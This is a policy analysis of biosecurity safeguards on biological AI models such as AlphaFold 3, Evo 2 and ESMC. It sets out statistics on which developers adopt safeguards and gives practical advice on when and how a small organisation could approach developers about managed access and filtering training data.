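A question mark means the code is based on partial evidence. The safeguard column excludes limits on access, because counting them would give every restricted release a safeguard by definition. "Supports other products" covers models that a company gives away to attract customers and models that it shares while using them to develop medicines.

| Release | Sector | Release strategy | Business model | Main funding | Risk assessment | Safeguard |
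|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaProteo (2024) | Company | Selected users | Supports other products? | Parent company | None? | None? |
| Chai-1 (2024) | Company | Open weights | Supports other products? | Investors? | None? | None? |
| AlphaFold 3 weights (2024) | Company | Weights on request | Supports other products | Parent company | Yes | None? |
| Boltz-1 (2024) | University | Open weights | Earns nothing | Unknown | None? | None? |
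| ESMC, first release (2024) | Company | Partly open | Sells access | Investors | None? | None |
| Evo 2 (2025) | Nonprofit | Open weights | Earns nothing | Philanthropy? | Yes | Yes |
| Boltz-2 (2025) | University? | Open weights | Earns nothing? | Unknown | None? | None? |
| AlphaGenome (2025) | Company | Hosted, then weights on request | Supports other products? | Parent company | None? | None? |
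| Chai-2 (2025) | Company | Selected users | Sells access | Investors? | None? | None |
| Latent-X (2025) | Company | Hosted | Sells access | Investors? | None? | None? |
| OpenFold preview (2025) | Nonprofit? | Open weights | Earns nothing | Unknown | None? | None? |
| Latent-X2 (2025) | Company | Selected users | Sells access | Investors? | None? | None |
| RFdiffusion3 (2025) | University | Open weights | Earns nothing | Unknown | None? | None? |
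| Biohub's ESMC and ESMFold2 (2026) | Nonprofit | Open weights and hosted | Earns nothing | Philanthropy | Yes | Yes |
| Boltz's design systems (2026) | Company | Hosted? | Sells access | Investors | None? | None? |
| GenomeOcean v1.2 (2026) | Government? | Open weights | Earns nothing | Government | None? | None? |
| xTrimoPGLM (date uncertain) | Company | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | None? | None? |
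| Trion-1 (2026) | University | Unknown | Earns nothing? | Unknown | None? | None? |
| Single-cell model (2026) | University? | Open weights | Earns nothing | Unknown | None | None |

Two of these codes are debatable. Biohub launched its filtered platform and its downloadable weights together, so the release counts as having a filter even though people who download the weights avoid it. The AlphaFold 3 row covers only the weights, and the server's block on viral sequences does not apply to them.

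### How each predictor scores

Only two of the 19 releases have a safeguard. Someone who always guessed "none" would be right 17 times, so a useful predictor has to be right at least 18 times.

The next table gives each predictor two scores. The first is based on hindsight, predicting a safeguard for every release in any group where more than half the releases had one. The second is based on the prediction people would normally make beforehand, that companies, restricted releases or sellers of access will have safeguards. Funding has no second score because there is no obvious reason to expect safeguards from one type of funder more than another. Where sector has only two labels, nonprofits and the government laboratory count as academic.

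| Predictor | Releases with a safeguard, by group | Correct with hindsight | Correct with the usual prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always guess "none" | 2 of 19 (11%) | 17 | 17 |
| Sector, two labels | Corporate 0 of 10; academic 2 of 9 (22%) | 17 | 7 |
| Sector, four labels | Company 0 of 10; university 0 of 5; nonprofit 2 of 3 (67%); government 0 of 1 | 18 | Not applicable |
| Release strategy | Open or partly open 2 of 10 (20%); restricted 0 of 7; unknown 0 of 2 | 17 | 10 |
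| Business model | Sells access 0 of 5; supports other products 0 of 4; earns nothing 2 of 9 (22%); unknown 0 of 1 | 17 | 12 |
| Main funding | Philanthropy 2 of 2 (100%); investors 0 of 6; parent company 0 of 3; government 0 of 1; unknown 0 of 7 | 19 | Not applicable |

The usual predictions about sector, release strategy and business model all do worse than always guessing "none". The sector prediction is wrong about all ten company releases and right about seven of the other nine, or seven of 19 overall.

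Funding source gets a perfect score, but the score deserves little confidence because it depends on two projects, and no known requirement from a funder led to either safeguard. The projects also share a biosecurity researcher, so they are not fully independent. A single safeguard assigned at random to one of the 19 releases would fall on one of the two philanthropic ones 11% of the time. The score would also no longer be perfect if an analyst treated NVIDIA's computing time as Evo 2's main funding, because one safeguard would then fall under philanthropy and the other under a corporate partner.

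ESM3 and the AlphaFold 3 server both came from companies and had safeguards, so the hindsight rules that favour nonprofits or philanthropic funding get both wrong. If they were added, two of 12 company releases (17%) would have safeguards, against two of nine (22%) from everyone else. The rates for the three known business models would be just as close, at 17%, 20% and 22%. Adding them to the main table would be unfair, because they come to mind partly for their safeguards, but these two releases would be enough to remove the apparent advantage of nonprofits.

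Uncertain codes could have the same effect. Thirteen of the 17 "none" codes carry a question mark, seven of them for companies. If two of those seven companies had safeguards, the corporate rate would be 20%. Most of the uncertain codes are probably right, given how rare safeguards are in Epoch AI's survey, but the comparison between sectors depends on all of them.

### Predictors that overlap

Even with perfect coding, these 19 releases could not show which predictor matters, because the predictors mostly divide them in the same way. Companies made every release with a known commercial purpose and none of the releases that earn their developers nothing. Sector is therefore almost the same variable here as business model, if business model is coded only as commercial or non-commercial.

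Release strategy overlaps heavily with sector. Of the 17 releases with known access terms, seven are restricted corporate releases and eight are open releases from other developers. The other two, Chai-1 and the first ESMC release, are company models whose weights anyone could download. No university, nonprofit or government laboratory in the table withheld its weights from the public. To find out whether hosting matters more than sector, a researcher would need several cases where one did, and should search for them deliberately because a list of prominent models may contain none.

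Sector and release strategy overlap less in the wider field. Ruiz Serra and colleagues found that academic organisations took part in 85% of 383 biological AI models and industry in 38%. Those shares add up to 123%, so at least 23% of the models involved both. The share with openly accessible weights was 30% for purely academic models and 47% for collaborations between academia and industry. A larger sample should therefore contain more of the mixed cases that could separate the effect of sector from that of release strategy. These figures do not prove that academics are less open than their partners, because many developers in every group disclosed nothing about access.

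### How many safeguards a real test would need

A common rule of thumb in statistics is to have about ten events per predictor. Here, an event is a biological AI model with a safeguard, the rarer of the two outcomes. With fewer events, a statistical model can fit chance patterns in the sample, which probably explains the perfect score for funding.

Testing four predictors together would take about 40 safeguarded models, or ten per predictor. Epoch AI's survey contains about 17 outside the frontier LLMs, enough for one predictor. Some statisticians accept as few as five per predictor, which would allow three. If most of the 17 are research agents and only six are biological AI models, there are too few to test even one predictor at ten models each.

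Even more safeguarded models are needed if each predictor has several groups. Comparing four sectors takes three estimates, because each of the other three must be compared with the first. Two release strategies take one estimate, three business models take two, and four kinds of funder take three. These nine estimates require about 90 safeguarded models. At the survey's rate of 1.4%, a researcher would have to examine about 6,200 models to find them, more than five times as many as Epoch AI did.

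Adding more models without safeguards would not help much. A study could compare the 17 models with safeguards to 50 or 100 similar models without them, instead of all 1,174, and lose little precision. But with only 17 models with safeguards, it could properly test at most one predictor. New releases will add some. Epoch AI's *Publications* page dates the survey to 20 February 2026, so it could not have included Biohub's release in May.

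### Visibility

Looking only at famous models overstates how common safeguards are. In the coded table, 11% of releases have a safeguard. If that rate held for the 1,174 models in the survey that are not frontier LLMs, about 124 of them would have one, but only 17 do. A model's visibility might therefore predict safeguards better than anything about its developer's institution.

The survey allows a rough test, though Epoch AI did not publish the counts used here, which are reconstructed. Of the 72 notable models, 25 (35%) have safeguards. If all 22 frontier LLMs are among the 72, they account for 21 of the 25, leaving four safeguarded models among the other 50.

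| Models other than frontier LLMs | Number | With a safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Notable | 50 | 4 (8%) |
| Not notable | 1,124 | 13 (1.2%) |
| Total | 1,174 | 17 (1.4%) |

The notable models have safeguards about seven times as often as the others. If visibility made no difference, there would be only about a 1 in 200 chance of finding four or more of the 17 models with safeguards in such a small group. This is stronger statistical evidence than there is for any of the four main predictors.

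Safeguards that Epoch AI missed in models no researcher reviewed by hand may explain some of the gap, but probably not all of it. For the two rates to be equal, about 90 of the less visible models would need safeguards, and the language model would need to have missed about 77 of them.

The definition of "notable" is a more serious problem. The researchers used fixed criteria such as citations and GitHub stars, but they could also add a model at their own discretion. If they sometimes chose a model because people had discussed its biosecurity risks, the comparison would be partly circular. One or more of the four may also be research agents, such as Google's AI Co-Scientist.

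Visibility could also create a false difference between sectors. Suppose companies built half of the 50 notable models but only a tenth of the others, and that sector made no difference. About 2.4% of corporate models would then have safeguards, compared with 1.3% of the rest. Companies would look nearly twice as careful only because a larger share of their models is well known. Comparisons between sectors should therefore be made among models that are similarly well known.

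Visibility is still less accurate as a yes-or-no rule than always guessing "none". Predicting a safeguard for every notable model and none for the others would be right for 1,115 of the 1,174 models (95%), while always guessing "none" would be right for 1,157 (98.6%). Visibility is more useful for deciding where to look, but looking only at notable models would miss 13 of the 17 safeguarded ones.

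### Model ability

Developers may add safeguards because their models are more capable, but capable models also tend to become famous. Villalobos and Atanasov gave ESM3 and AlphaFold 3 as examples in *Announcing Expanded Biology AI Coverage*, but both are also among the best-known models, so it is hard to tell whether capability or fame led to the safeguards.

Some pairs of releases in the coded table have similar abilities but different precautions. Boltz-1 was roughly as capable as AlphaFold 3, according to Teran, yet only DeepMind is known to have assessed the risk. The two releases of ESMC are a closer match, since Biohub appears to have released the same model that EvolutionaryScale had offered in 2024, but only Biohub's release came with a filter. Ability cannot explain either difference, though it might explain the one between Evo 2 and GenomeOcean, because Evo 2 has nearly ten times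 as many parameters.

Parameter count is a poor measure of danger, however. Teran describes EVEREST, a benchmark that tests how well models predict the effects of mutations in viruses. Small tools built for that purpose generally did better than large general models such as Evo 2, although the general models were tested without further training on viral data. A little-known specialised tool may therefore be more useful to someone with bad intentions than a well-known large model.

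Models trained on pathogen data do not reliably have safeguards either. Epoch AI found 38 models trained on GISAID, a collection of influenza and coronavirus sequences. Even if all 17 safeguarded models were among them, 21 would have no documented safeguard. RAND's risk ratings would be a better measure of dangerous ability than size or training data, but researchers would first need to match them with Epoch AI's safeguard records.

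### Safety staff

To add a safeguard, a developer may need someone on the team who can recognise the risks. Google DeepMind has a responsibility team and Biohub has a safety team, so four of the 19 releases came from organisations known to have in-house safety staff. One of the four has a safeguard (25%), compared with one of the other 15 (7%). The safeguarded release among those 15 is Evo 2, whose team brought in biosecurity specialists from Stanford. If those specialists are counted as safety staff, two of the five releases with expert help have a safeguard, and none of the other 14 do.

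Expert help is even more closely associated with risk assessment. Three of the five releases with expert help have an assessment, and none of the other 14 has a confirmed one. Part of this association is true by definition, because Epoch AI counts consulting biosecurity experts as a form of risk assessment. Other developers may also employ safety staff without saying so, and an organisation whose leaders already care about misuse is more likely to hire them.

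Money explains some of the difference in staffing. *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools* (2025), from the US nonprofit Engineering Biology Research Consortium, considered managed access too expensive for academic groups and warned that developers need security experts to tell them which threats to guard against. Even a cheap precaution, such as leaving dangerous sequences out of the training data, requires someone who can identify them. Money alone does not provide that expertise, and although Zhou and colleagues trained GenomeOcean on a national supercomputer, its model card reports no safeguard.

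## Choosing which developers to approach, and how

An organisation with one or two staff cannot share its guidance with every developer. Epoch AI's survey implies that developers release more than 60 models a month, not counting frontier LLMs. A call is most useful when the model could be dangerous, the developer has not yet made the important decisions, and nobody on the team knows much about biosecurity. Even with better predictors, picking the developers most likely to adopt safeguards would be a mistake, because some of them would adopt them unprompted.

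### Ranking models by risk

NTI's managed access framework is the most detailed tool available for this, and it sorts models rather than developers. A developer finds its type of model in a list of eight, reads how someone could misuse that type, and judges how much its own model would help them do it. For protein engineering, the misuses include making a known toxin more harmful. Carter and Butchello name three features that can raise a model's risk level: new experimental data, working designs very unlike anything in nature, and the ability to handle many kinds of organism.

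Their example for level 2 is a model trained on sequences from many forms of life that nobody has validated in the laboratory. For level 3, it is a model that redesigns a virus commonly used in gene therapy so that it escapes people's existing immunity, but that probably would not work for other viruses. The level determines who should get access:

| Risk level | Who may have the full model | Who may use a hosted version |
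|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | Legitimate users with a reason to use the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| 4, high | Legitimate users with a specific project that needs the tool | Legitimate users with a reason to use the tool |

An identifiable, legitimate user has a working email address or phone number and belongs to a relevant institution or group. To confirm that someone has a reason to use the tool, the developer might hold a video call, check a government ID and look up the person's publications. For a specific project, it would also check grant documents or contact a colleague. Several of the experts Carter and Butchello interviewed warned that such checks favour established institutions over newer or poorer ones, particularly in the Global South. One wanted a person rather than software to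 make the decision.

An outsider can estimate a model's level from a grant summary or a paper on its predecessor. The estimate will be rough because there is no established method for assigning levels. Carter and Butchello expect few tools at levels 3 and 4. If one model in 20 were at those levels, the organisation would have about three new ones a month to consider, which is manageable. It need not approach developers at level 1. EBRC argues for proportionate measures because biological design tools matter to fields such as vaccine development and agriculture.

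The framework is stricter than current good practice. Evo 2 resembles the level 2 example. Scientists have since made working viruses with Evo models, which could raise its level, but leaving dangerous viruses out of its training data may have lowered it. The framework would allow open access to Evo 2's weights only if the model belongs at level 1, yet Evo 2 is one of the field's most careful releases. An organisation that insists on the full framework may therefore get no safeguards from a team that would gladly have left out some data.

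### What RAND's work adds

RAND's planned calculator would make the first estimate easier. Developers will enter their model's characteristics and deployment plans, and receive a risk estimate with pointers to voluntary safeguards. RAND says the result will not serve as a safety certificate. A developer who wants a low score can make the model seem safer than it is, so the organisation could ask to see the inputs as well as the score.

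RAND's August 2026 report, which Guerra led, is about attackers. According to ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026), the report sorts them into six profiles, from a poorly resourced individual or small group to a state with research close to America's. It covers only catastrophes at least about ten times the scale of COVID-19. The nine strategies fall into four classes, which Axios describes as managing access to information, disrupting access to materials, detecting misuse and deterring attacks.

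Cutting off information and materials may stop a lone attacker, but a state program mostly has to be deterred. Safeguards on a model should therefore help most against people who could not build a similar model themselves, which is a reason to pay attention to easy-to-use tools, including websites that require no programming. The analysts also think that AI companies, DNA suppliers and government agencies could spot patterns by sharing warning signs. A developer who hosts a model and keeps logs could contribute to this, but one who has published the weights would have little to share.

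Other RAND work uses different categories. *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development and Use* (Dettman, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) arranges countermeasures by the steps in creating a biological threat. *Building Resilience Against Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Biological Threats* describes a January 2026 workshop where 22 participants worked on separate parts of the chain, such as AI models and supply chains. None of these schemes divides developers into academic and corporate.

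### When to call, and whom to ask for

The best time to call depends on the release strategy, because publishing weights rules out most later safeguards.

| | Planned open weights | Hosted service | Private model |
|---|---|---|---|
| When to make contact | Before the team settles its training data | Before launch, or when the host adds a model or rewrites its terms | Before the owner shares, sells or publishes the model |
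| Whom to ask for | The research leader and whoever assembles the data | Whoever runs the service, then whoever writes the terms | The head of research or security |
| Safeguards still possible | Leaving out data, testing, sending weights only to applicants | User checks, filters, monitoring | Internal access limits, protection against theft, terms for partners |
| Who else has influence | Funder, data supplier, computing partner, journal, model host | Cloud provider, large customers, the model's original developer | Partners and investors |

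The organisation has to hear early about models that will be released openly, and grant announcements are a good way to find them. AI BioDesign, the Seattle collaboration announced in September 2026, has promised open models, so its leaders are worth calling now. A staff member at the Institute for Protein Design took part in the NTI project and could be the first contact.

Data suppliers may know even earlier. GISAID, the collection of influenza and coronavirus sequences, requires users to register with an institutional email address and accept its terms. Its operators could send guidance to every registered user, including people who have not yet begun training a model. They might not agree to do so, but sending GISAID one email would take less work than finding those developers individually.

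A team that has finished training its model can still test it and restrict access to the weights. Hugging Face lets developers require users to register and accept a licence before downloading, so a small group doesn't have to run its own service, though someone still has to read the applications.

The team may worry that a journal will refuse a paper with restricted materials. *Science* has already published one, a study by Microsoft researchers on how AI-designed sequences could get past DNA screening. The researchers arranged tiered access to the riskier data and tools with IBBIS, an international biosecurity organisation. The organisation approaching the team can show this example to both the author and the editor. It should also consider what the paper itself reveals. A detailed account of how a team got dangerous output from its own model could be an information hazard, meaning a finding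 that is scientifically valuable but could help someone cause serious harm. RAND has a working paper on these hazards.

With a hosted service, the first call should establish what the host actually does:

- Does it compare requests and outputs with a list of pathogens and toxins?
- Does it know the people using the model, or only the company that resells it to them?
- Who looks at the logs, and what happens after a warning?
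- Can customers train the model further on their own data?
- Can a rejected user get the same model elsewhere?

A host with no monitoring could start by counting requests and checking its heaviest users more closely. NTI's *Developing Guardrails for AI Biodesign Tools* suggests a more ambitious option, which is to attach signed records of the design process to each design. DNA manufacturers could use these records to judge what a customer intends.

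Developers who keep a model private are usually the lowest priority to approach, unless the model is very dangerous. But their plans can change quickly. AlphaFold 3 went from a restricted server to downloadable weights in six months, and Biohub opened ESMC's largest version after EvolutionaryScale's team joined it. News of an acquisition, a major partnership or a forthcoming paper is a good reason to contact the developer.

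### What different organisations found difficult

Two of Carter and Butchello's six case studies suggest that developers could use help with legal fees and vetting users. A small international organisation had built a tool that disguises dangerous sequences in order to test DNA screening. It wanted to share the tool with vetted users, but expected to have to pay lawyers and spend staff time on each applicant. A small foundation that distributes biological datasets had already paid substantial legal fees, although it restricted access mainly so that contributors could publish first.

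A US national laboratory working on biodefence was well equipped to manage access but had to improvise its risk assessment by consulting biosecurity experts. An organisation that funds and develops health-related models also had to improvise its assessment this way, and complained about the lack of guidance on matching safeguards to risks. An international vaccine collaboration struggled most with governance across countries, including export controls and legal liability.

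Lack of money was therefore a problem mainly for the small organisations, while uncertainty about risk affected both small and large ones. None of the six was an ordinary university group or a company selling design tools, so the cases cannot be used to compare those two. Few of the wider project's named participants came from companies either, and only one worked for a biotechnology company, Asimov. An organisation using the framework with start-ups should expect to adapt it.

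Several interviewees wanted standard licences. Writing one good licence template and a short risk worksheet may be a better use of a small staff's time than making another 20 introductory calls, because start-ups and university groups could both use them.

### A university group and a company with similar models

Suppose a university group and a start-up each plan to publish the weights of a model that designs enzymes. In six months, both will start training on public protein sequences from many organisms, and they will then test a few hundred designs in the laboratory. Neither team wants to work on pathogens, but both models will be general and may produce unfamiliar proteins that work. Level 2 seems a reasonable starting estimate, to be reviewed after the laboratory tests.

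The technical advice is the same for both teams. Each should have a biosecurity specialist help choose which viral and toxin sequences to leave out of the training data. Before training, it should write down which test results would make it delay or restrict the release. If the model still looks like level 2, the team should put the weights behind a registration page and use a licence that allows sharing only with identifiable, legitimate users, which the MIT licence would not do. If a team refuses to restrict the weights, the organisation should still press it to exclude the sequences, which takes little work at this stage.

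Knowing the developer's sector helps with the rest of the conversation. At the university, a doctoral student may be assembling the data and may leave soon after publication, so the research leader should name a permanent employee to handle applications. The university probably has lawyers who can review a licence, but they work for the whole institution and may be slow. The group also has to satisfy its journal and funder. Its junior members need credit for the release, and a citable description of the safeguards might help them get it.

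The start-up can decide faster if its chief executive is interested. It may not need to publish in a journal, so it can delay releasing the weights without giving up a paper. It may resist a registration page that puts off customers, but a company selling industrial enzymes loses little by leaving human viruses out of its training data.

Institutional oversight also differs. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, found that US research oversight applies mainly to federally funded work, leaving gaps elsewhere. So the university probably has a biosafety office, while the start-up may have nothing similar. But current federal policy generally exempts computer-based work, so the office may never have reviewed a model. The caller can ask the office for help but should not assume that it has already approved the project.

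Size could reverse some of these differences. A five-person start-up may have no lawyer, while a large university institute may have several people who can manage access, so the caller should ask each developer about its staff. If there is time to help only one team, it should be the one that will settle its training data first. If the dates are the same, it should be the one without a biosecurity adviser.

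### How targeting goes wrong

The easiest mistake is to contact developers after release, because that is when models become visible. Even a connection to the right institution can fail to reach the team building the model, as happened with GenomeOcean's June 2026 version. A scientist at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory took part in the NTI project, whose framework came out in January. Five months later, the laboratory's genome institute released the model with added viral genomes and no documented safeguard. The two groups may never have discussed it. Once the weights are public, the organisation can ask about the next version and its data, but should not spend long on the current one.

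Famous developers are more likely than others to have an adviser already, though they are also tempting to approach because they are easy to find and a success with one looks impressive. Some of the models that most need attention may be small tools for predicting how mutations change a virus, built by groups that few people outside virology have heard of. A monthly search of new papers for models trained on pathogen data would find some of them. The organisation could reserve a fixed share of its calls, perhaps a third, for developers it finds this way.

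Crossing hosted services off the list because their weights are private is just as risky. Many have no documented filter, judging by Epoch AI's survey. Under the framework, hosting justifies lighter checks on users only if the host provides appropriate oversight. A website does not meet that condition if it accepts any sequence from any visitor and its staff never look at the logs.
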